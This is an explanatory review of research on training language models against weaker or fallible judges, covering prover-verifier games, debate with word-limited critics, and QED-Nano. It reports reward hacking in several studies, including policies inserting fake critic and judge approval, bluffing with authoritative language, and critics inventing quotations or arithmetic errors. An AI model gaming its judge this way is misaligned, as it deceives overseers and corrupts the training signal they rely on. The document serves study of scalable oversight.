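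Even on these problems, the link held only for some verifiers. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father ended with the conclusion that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

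Training on the verifier's score alone made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. The human data for this comparison come from the same flawed pilot, so they are only suggestive.

The theory behind the game doesn't show how well a person will do as the verifier because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, classical proofs of soundness treat the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. The contractors' instructions said they might not have time to read everything and should guess if time ran out, so the test partly measured how quickly they could read a solution. A long solution would do badly even if every step were clear, so some of the harm from training on correctness alone might disappear without the time limit. Mathematicians who spend hours on a research proof are also very different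 readers from these contractors.

Two other features of the study limit what it shows about proofs. The study asked contractors to judge the whole solution, but counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key. A contractor who rejected a solution with the right answer because of a broken step would have been marked wrong. The study also left out any problem for which a prover's attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. This made it possible to compare correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, but it removed the problems the prover could not solve, for which any accepted solution is wrong.

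The method also needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would still write legible solutions to problems without them, but they did not test this.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may arise partly because the prover works out the answer in the same text that has to convince the verifier, so pressure to write simply may interfere with its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the prover's working into a readable solution.

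Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. When they reproduced the original method, their prover solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained on correctness alone and 9.6% for the untrained model. They then kept the accurate solver unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. Accuracy barely changed, at 56.9%.

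Kim and Lee's reproduction supports the finding that training for legibility lowers accuracy, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because they used a different training algorithm and gave the sneaky prover the right answer. They also say that the lack of any reasoning before the written solution could have been another main cause of the low accuracy.

The study did not test human readers, and a single sample shows that training against a small verifier can remove a step that a person would want to see. The problem says that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the honest translator gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the missing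 step.

The conflict between accuracy and legibility also appears, more weakly, in models not trained with this game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 samples of working from 12 openly available models and gave weaker models the opening parts to continue. The more accurate a model was, the less useful its working tended to be to the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, was among the most accurate and came first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both. The study measured whether weaker models could use unfinished working, which is related to, but different from, checking a finished solution.

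### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games described so far, the verifier reads one message and decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that this is a serious restriction. Anil and colleagues proved a match between equilibria and sound verifiers under limits on the two sides' strategies, but the match can fail without those limits. Hammond and Adam-Day instead let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, and trained it to do well in the worst case as well as on average.

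In one of their tasks, questions help the verifier decide whether two networks of points and links have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover keeps finding good matches, the verifier has evidence that the networks are the same, and the prover can't prepare its answers without knowing which points the verifier will pick.

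They also tested the idea on computer programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But a later change to the training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of that advantage may have come from a weak baseline. This study had no human readers either.

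A verifier that can ask questions still needs to be competent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which used language models without further training, points out that a verifier near the limit of its ability may reject sound arguments as well as accept flawed ones. The paper's strong results on a set of difficult science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

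Researchers have also used the sneaky role to produce realistic errors for training critics. In *SPC* (2025), a model rewrote correct steps in a solution as wrong ones. To check that a rewritten step was wrong, another model repeatedly tried to finish the solution from both the original step and the rewritten one. The rewritten step counted as wrong only if every attempt from it failed and at least 75% of attempts from the original succeeded. Hammond and Adam-Day warn, though, that training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one might also make it better at manipulating people.

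## A mathematics model trained against a weaker judge

Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to keep their verifier reliable. The tasks that most need oversight have no answer key, so a developer may have to train against whatever judge is available. In a study of this situation published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems against a fixed, weaker judge and recorded how the model learned to fool the judge. They then added a critic, which argues to the judge that the solution is wrong, to test whether this would keep the judge reliable.

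### The models and the hidden answer key

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each has a known final answer. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below 67% and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

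For each problem, the policy reasons in private and then writes a solution for the judge. Its reward is the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. A response without a final answer in the required format gets a negative reward, and the prompt tells the policy that all the questions are solvable. Giving up therefore always gets a lower reward than guessing, so the study doesn't test whether a model can learn to admit failure.

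For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy with RLVR, which shows roughly how well it could do if the judge were always right about the final answer.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Under RLAIF, the reward can rise because the policy solves more problems or because the judge accepts more wrong answers. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key. They summarized the comparison with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated from four counts:

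- **TP** (true positives): correct solutions that the judge accepts
- **FN** (false negatives): correct solutions that the judge rejects
- **FP** (false positives): wrong solutions that the judge accepts
- **TN** (true negatives): wrong solutions that the judge rejects

The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The result is 1 if the judge is always right, −1 if it is always wrong, and 0 if its verdicts carry no information about which solutions are correct. Here are three invented cases, each with 1,000 solutions:

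| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | Share accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 630 | 70 | 60 | 240 | 69% | 87% | 0.69 |
| Late in training | 588 | 12 | 320 | 80 | 91% | 67% | 0.31 |
| Judge that ignores correctness | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 86% | 0 |

In the first row, the numerator is 630 × 240 − 60 × 70 = 147,000. The denominator is the square root of 690 × 700 × 300 × 310, or about 211,900, so the fraction is about 0.69.

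Between the first two rows, the number of correct solutions drops from 700 to 600, while the share of solutions accepted rises from 69% to 91%. In the second row, the judge accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, and the MCC is less than half its earlier value. The share accepted is the reward, so a developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

The last row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. This judge accepts 95% of solutions whether or not they are correct, but it is still right 86% of the time because 900 of the 1,000 solutions are correct. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC for this reason, since it is high only when a classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix.

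Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that measures like the MCC change with how common each class is. If the judge keeps the error rates in the first row while the share of correct solutions rises from 70% to 90%, the MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.56. The MCC could therefore fall simply because the policy is getting better. That effect should be small here, because the policy's accuracy in this study was roughly between 65% and 75% before any hacking, and a rise across that range would lower the MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68.

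### What the policy learned without a critic

When training involved only the policy and the judge, the reward kept rising. Accuracy on the held-out problems rose briefly and then fell, while the judge's MCC declined steadily. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with a reward that had no upper limit, but here it happened even though the reward could not go above 1.

These measurements come from problems the policy had not trained on, so it had learned some general way of getting wrong answers accepted. In the transcripts, the policy used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also began to add remarks in the voice of the judge or of a critic, although this version of training had no critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

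In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, during the day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch the secretary mentions having already typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible after lunch?

The policy's solution assumed that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. That gives 2⁷, or 128, orders. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the solution counts only the order 9, 5, 2. It misses 5, 9, 2 and 5, 2, 9, as well as 5, 2 without letter 9. The correct total is 704.

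After giving its argument, the policy added a long passage in which an imaginary critic finds no flaws and an imaginary judge calls the logic clean. The real judge restated the argument step by step and accepted it without questioning the assumption about letter 9.

Over the training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters were fixed, so this came entirely from changes in the policy's solutions. The policy had learned to write solutions that the judge checked less carefully, which is a more general exploit than hiding a particular kind of error.

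### Adding a critic

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward for winning. They hoped that a judge who could not find an error alone could recognize it once the opposing model pointed it out.

In an earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about short stories. The judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted, and the researchers tested whether more skilful debaters led the judge to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues show the judge the whole problem, have the policy write its own solution instead of defending an assigned answer, and mainly test whether those solutions improve.

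One model plays both the solver and the critic, with different prompts. A debate goes as follows.

1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a critique.
3. In some versions, the solver writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads everything and votes on whether the solver's original answer is correct.

If a share r of the votes favours the solver, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for exceeding the limit grows with the excess. The limit doesn't apply to private reasoning.

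To train the turns together, the program picks one turn at random and plays the debate once up to that point. It then samples several responses for that turn and plays each one out to a verdict. Because the samples share an opening, differences between their rewards depend more on the responses themselves.

Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post about the study that the critic is no longer needed after training, when a developer would keep only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's first response is correct.

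In some runs the prompt instructed the critic to be honest, which included confirming that a solution was correct when it was, and in others to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The prompt made no difference in the end, because the reward favoured attacking in both cases. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

### How much the critic helped

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also somewhat higher. On the held-out problems, the policy reached 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for RLVR, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR.

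These figures pool three runs without a critic and four with a critic, while the RLVR figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The comparison of peaks probably understates the critic's practical benefit. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop, and training too long without a critic would produce a model that scores below 72.6%. Stopping late does much less harm when the critic is used.

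Slower training may explain part of the stability. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. At that pace, the solver would take longer to start exploiting the judge's weaknesses even if the critic had no effect. But accuracy with the critic had levelled off by about 40% of the way through the run and then held, which doesn't look like the same collapse happening later.

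Kenton and colleagues also tested earlier versions of each player against later versions of the other, because the win rate could stay steady even while both players kept adapting to each other. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn.

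Some of the critiques were useful. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two expressions that add up to 8. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The solver had used a value that no set of positive real numbers can produce. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, noting that the solver's equation had one real root at that value instead of the three it needed. The judge ruled against the solution.

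In another example, the solver was right, but the critic claimed that its treatment of a special case was contradictory. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. Late in training, critics often raised objections of this kind, such as disputing whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These occasionally won a few votes, but seldom a majority.

### When the critic fools the judge

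The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They expect a critic to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

Adding a critic gives both players an incentive to exploit the judge. The word limits keep the critic from winning too easily, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution was catastrophically wrong.

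In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics against a weaker judge, and got a more surprising result. The critic learned to make harsh and unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

This is possible because training compares attempts with each other. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and the acceptance rates drop to 30% and 10%. The judge is now right only 48% of the time, and its MCC has fallen from 0.53 to 0.21. But a correct solution receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still pushes the solver towards correct solutions.

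The kind of mistake the judge makes therefore matters as much as the number of mistakes. Accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for being convincing without being correct, while rejecting a correct one only withholds reward. The MCC reflects both kinds of mistake, so a fall in the MCC doesn't by itself show that the policy is getting worse.

The same reasoning suggests why an unrestricted critic did more damage in the Google DeepMind runs. When the critic wins almost every time, correct and wrong solutions both get almost no reward, so the solver has little to learn from. The remaining reward may go to solutions that withstand long attacks for reasons unrelated to correctness. One model played both roles in those runs, so training the critic may also have interfered with the solver.

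Wells and colleagues' choice of problems may also partly explain their result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to work within that limit. The published curves also come from a single random seed.

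### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning before the verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It was now unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge faster than the original one. Adding a critic slowed the judge's decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, probably because the critic alone already kept that judge's verdicts reliable.

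In debates before the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver, when it could reply, also used capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when there was a rebuttal, but neither player made the kind of arguments Kenton and colleagues had hoped for.

In another set of runs, the prompt told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the solver complied, sometimes clumsily, and one visible solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training, both with and without a critic, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. Without a critic, it later fooled the judge, as in the earlier runs.

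Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. If so, a model can still learn a good deal of honest mathematics from a fallible judge before exploiting the judge's errors becomes the easier way to earn reward. The sneaky prover's training differed because it rewarded wrong answers, which reinforced the prover's instructions.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the critic to argue for the wrong verdict while using the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because the invented errors often won votes. The judge did worse, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The researchers call the whole test relatively mild because the misbehaviour came from a prompt. A model that had learned a harmful goal in earlier training might be harder to correct.

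### Whether the critic has to be trained

Several simpler alternatives failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the peak and made the subsequent decline faster. In preliminary tests, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the two have to learn together.

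Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a different result without training any models. It generated 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver and critic each used the best of several attempts. On programming questions, solutions chosen by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed this, but also choosing the critic's best attempts barely changed the solver's accuracy.

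The two results may not conflict. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than thousands of training attempts do. It also can't produce a trick that spreads from one question to another, such as the imaginary critic's approval in the letter problem. A fixed critic may therefore work for selection but fail once the solver has learned what the critic tends to accept. Arcadia Alignment, whose main analysis used only 28 questions, regards the value of a stronger critic as unsettled.

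*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, again without training. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, cutting the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to show that these two conditions always determine whether a critic helps.

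Kenton and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with a critic that was better at assessing solutions than at guiding the judge to the right verdict. They froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. Even a critic that can detect an error may earn its reward more easily by exploiting the judge's weaknesses than by explaining the error.

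### Learning to persuade and learning mathematics

Under RLVR, the policy earned much higher reward on the training problems than on the held-out ones. The gap was smaller under RLAIF, with or without a critic. This matters for oversight because the policy's skill at getting high scores from the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at solving them.

Training on a fifth of the original problems made the difference larger. RLVR's training reward rose faster, but its accuracy on held-out problems was lower, which suggests the policy was overfitting. RLAIF's gap between training and held-out performance also widened, but by much less, and its policy began to fool the judge sooner.

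Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand the result, but they offer an intuitive explanation. Each kind of problem needs its own mathematics, while a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem. With an answer key, the policy can also memorize the answer to each training problem, which is harder when the judge doesn't know the answers.

If the first explanation is right, removing most of the problems on which the judge makes mistakes may not help much. A policy could learn a trick from the few that remain and use it everywhere.

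### Judging the answer instead of the argument

The study falls just outside the proof setting because its judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the argument is valid. Rejecting a right answer because of a broken step counts as a mistake, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues' contractors. The 74.7% figure is therefore a share of correct answers, and the study doesn't show how many of the arguments behind them were sound.

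The rule also changes what a critic can achieve. A proof fails if one necessary step fails, so a critic only has to show the judge that step. When a solution is judged by its final answer, a broken step doesn't settle the question, since the answer might still be right. The judge may have to work out the answer itself, which a weaker judge has trouble doing. Kenton and colleagues think this takes away some of debate's expected advantage, which suggests a critic could be more useful for proofs.

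But proofs also give a dishonest critic more ways to mislead the judge. A critic can always claim that a step left to the reader needed more detail. A judge who only checks final answers can dismiss this complaint if the answer is correct, but a judge of proofs has to decide whether the missing step is routine or a real gap, and a weaker judge may not know.

In practice, the judge did not always separate the two questions. In the problem about the smallest product, it agreed with the critic that the solver had used an impossible value, then tried at length to find the true minimum and failed. It eventually rejected the solution because a crucial step was wrong.

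## A small proof writer trained against a stronger judge

Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to fool a judge weaker than itself. In *QED-Nano* (April 2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina instead trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs, using a larger model's marks as the reward. The proofs improved, and the team found no clear evidence of reward hacking in a sample they inspected. This result needs an explanation if rewarding acceptance generally produces bluffs.

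### Three stages of training

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, often wrote proofs with circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the team blames on earlier training for final answers. They retrained it in three stages.

1. The model learns to imitate proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a specialist model with 685 billion parameters.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 proofs for each of 64 problems. A judge marks all 1,024, and GRPO makes the better-marked proofs more likely.
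3. The team extends the reinforcement learning with a "reasoning cache". The model works for a while, another model summarizes its progress, and the first model continues from the summary. This prepares it for long work on a single problem.

The team collected about 5,000 olympiad problems, then used the judge's marks to remove those that the starting model usually solved and those that it never solved in 128 attempts. Removing the hardest problems probably made bluffing less rewarding, because nearly every accepted proof for them would be wrong.

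The reward is a mark from 0 to 7. Each problem has its own marking scheme, with points for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn nothing, and point deductions. In one problem, each term of a sequence is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant, and the task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. A proof earns 1 point for a suitable upper bound on the number of divisors, 4 for showing that the sequence stays bounded, and 2 for deducing that it repeats. A proof that asserts boundedness without proving it doesn't earn the last 2 points. This makes it harder to earn marks by confident wording alone, because the judge has specific things to look for.

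### The training judge and the evaluation judge

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the training reward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes and gave the marks in the final evaluation.

To choose the training judge, Qu and colleagues compared candidate judges' marks with human marks on 438 solutions to 22 problems. They first subtracted each problem's average mark, because under GRPO a judge that is equally generous to every attempt at a problem does no harm. After this correction, GPT-OSS-20B's marks were off by 1.21 points on average. In a second comparison, with Gemini's marks as the standard, it did almost as well as a model six times its size. Like most published error rates, though, these results were measured on solutions from models that had never trained against the judge.

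Gemini's marks rose during training along with the training reward. A trick that worked only on GPT-OSS-20B would have raised only the reward, so the policy must have learned something more general. It could also have learned tricks specific to GPT-OSS-20B, which Gemini's verdicts would not reveal. A weakness common to both judges would raise both sets of marks, and an overly generous marking scheme could mislead both in the same way.

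### Scores and final answers

The evaluation used two sets of proof problems, which Gemini marked, and IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems with known final answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano, many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
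| GPT-OSS-20B (training judge) | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (evaluation judge) | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

In the "many attempts" row, the model combines ideas from several of its own proofs over many rounds, and a model judge picks the winner in a knockout tournament. This uses about 22 times as much text per problem as a single attempt.

The last column is the best evidence that the model learned mathematics and not just persuasion. Between imitation and the end of reinforcement learning, its score rose by 10 percentage points, or about 40 problems, on questions whose answers don't depend on any judge's opinion. It had not trained on a reward for final answers alone, and only becoming more persuasive would not have produced this gain.

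On IMO-ProofBench, though, almost all the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added half a point, well within the variation between runs. The training may have been too mild to expose the judge's weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' study, accuracy also rose before it fell, and a run that stopped early enough would have looked just as good.

### Reading 28 proofs

One member of the team, who had substantial experience with AI proofs, read the sample. It covered 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO. Each problem had two QED-Nano entries, one from a single attempt and one from a procedure in which the model marks and revises its own proofs and returns the one with the highest mark.

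The reader agreed with Gemini on most of the proofs. In every disagreement the notes record, Gemini judged the proof more generously. The team describes all but one of these differences as slight.

The exception was a proof of problem 2 from the 2025 IMO, which concerns two intersecting circles. The proof turned the geometry into a long algebraic calculation. It used the letter D for a point and then for a quantity, and later treated the square of D as that quantity. Another formula was wrong, and the proof skipped major calculations. Gemini gave it 7 out of 7, and the reader gave it 0.

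Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the problem. But reward hacking doesn't have to be deliberate, and selection alone could have made long, faulty calculations more common. Testing this would require counting such proofs before and after reinforcement learning, which the team did not report doing.

Gemini may also have missed a serious error in another proof, which applied a theorem about convex functions to a function that isn't convex. To show convexity, the proof calculated the first derivative and called it the second, which the reader described as "quite sneaky". The reader gave it 0 and remarked that the verifier had apparently missed the error. But the notes don't include Gemini's mark, and "verifier" could mean the model checking its own work.

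Both of these proofs came from the procedure in which the model marks its own work. On the same two problems, the reader gave the single-attempt proofs 6 out of 7. The procedure did better on seven other problems, in some cases raising the mark from 0 to 7, so choosing proofs by the model's own marks usually helped. But the procedure can also produce a convincing wrong proof of a problem that the model had nearly solved in one attempt.

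At least one agreement between the reader and Gemini is weak evidence that the verdict was correct, because the reader found a long coordinate proof too complex to check fully and decided to trust Gemini. A single reader can also overlook errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes errors in difficult proofs as often plausible and intricate, so only some of several independent checks may find them. Its system accepts a proof only if the proof passes all eight checks by a model.

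A bluff succeeds only if a flawed proof gets high marks from Gemini. About 13 of the 28 entries received at least 6 points from Gemini, assuming it also gave high marks wherever the reader did. The reader gave one of these 0 points and another 4.

That is enough to rule out a complete breakdown like the one described in the podcast episode *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026). According to the episode, an independent expert checked 30 proofs that an automated grader at the AI company MiniMax had scored 0.99 out of 1 on average, and found only 17% of them correct. At that rate, about 11 of QED-Nano's 13 highly marked proofs would have been faulty.

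A smaller problem could easily have gone unnoticed. If a fifth of all highly marked proofs were worthless, a random sample of 13 would still contain at most one of them about 23% of the time. The sample also can't show whether training made bluffs more common, because the reader did not mark a matching set of proofs from the model just before reinforcement learning.

### Whether the judge was much stronger

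Gemini was much more capable than the policy, but it did not give the training reward. GPT-OSS-20B did, and although it has five times as many parameters as QED-Nano, it is no better at writing proofs. It scored about the same as the policy did after imitation, and the policy overtook it on ProofBench during reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues' judge was also about as capable as its policy at the start, so a large initial gap in problem-solving ability can't explain QED-Nano's good result or why the two studies ended differently.

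Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether hacking depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, or on the judge's own ability, whatever the policy. Most evidence fits both explanations. For example, hacking sped up when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, but weakening a judge also changes the gap.

Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, using eight judges in 12 pairings. The judge received the problem and the solution, but no correct answer or marking scheme. It had to answer yes or no to whether the final answer was right, without writing out any reasoning, and its confidence in "yes" became the reward.

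To measure the judge's ability, Wang used the AUC, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The gap was then

gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the policy's accuracy before training. Wang measured hacking by the fooled fraction,

(false-positive rate now − false-positive rate at the start) / (1 − false-positive rate at the start).

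The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. With the smaller policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.37.

Wang chose two comparisons before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In each, the pairing with the larger gap has the weaker judge. If the size of the gap determined how well a judge held up, the weaker judge should have held up at least as well as the stronger one.

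| Policy | Judge | Gap | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 22.5 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the weaker judge sooner and more often, despite the larger gap. Across all 12 pairings, the later fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and at −0.30 with the gap. Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and each pairing had only two to four runs.

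A judge's size poorly predicted how well it would resist accepting wrong answers. Three judges from different developers, each about 15 times larger than the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of its wrong answers late in training. Most of the wrong answers that Wang examined looked like ordinary solutions but had a faulty plan or an arithmetic error.

The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but no pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. With one judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the policies according to the answer key instead, the larger policy gained about 5 points, but the smaller one did not clearly improve. The lack of progress can therefore be clearly attributed to the judge only for the larger policy.

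These judges worked under much worse conditions than GPT-OSS-20B, which could reason before marking and had a detailed scheme to follow. Wang's results still suggest a better version of the original explanation: QED-Nano's training went well because its judge was good at marking these particular proofs, though not much better than the policy at writing them.

The training method also affects whether a model hacks its judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy quickly learned to fool a small judge on grade-school mathematics, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Adding a KL penalty largely prevented this. So did a penalty that steers training away from parameter settings where small changes have large effects. With this second penalty, training against a weaker judge worked as well as training against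 a stronger judge without the penalty. QED-Nano was trained without a KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why it didn't hack its judge.

Even a judge far more capable than the prover can accept bad proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at the two hard problems of the 2025 USAMO, all written by a significantly weaker model. Every attempt had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

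### Training a stricter judge

If the judge's ability matters most, developers could try to train better judges. Mahdavi and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for agreeing with human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. They then tested it in two ways.

The first test used 204 proofs from recent competitions. The second used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each of 19 hard problems with known final answers. The table gives results for majority verdicts from five readings, including results for the untrained model with a stricter prompt.

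| Judge | Precision on proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Precision on final answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | nearly 100% | 60% | 67% |
| After training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Untrained, strict prompt | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |

Precision more than doubled on proofs but hardly changed on final answers, where the difference is within the variation between runs. Based on the figures, the judge went from accepting 67% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones to accepting 17% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge became much stricter, but an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be right than before. A stricter prompt had about the same effect without any training.

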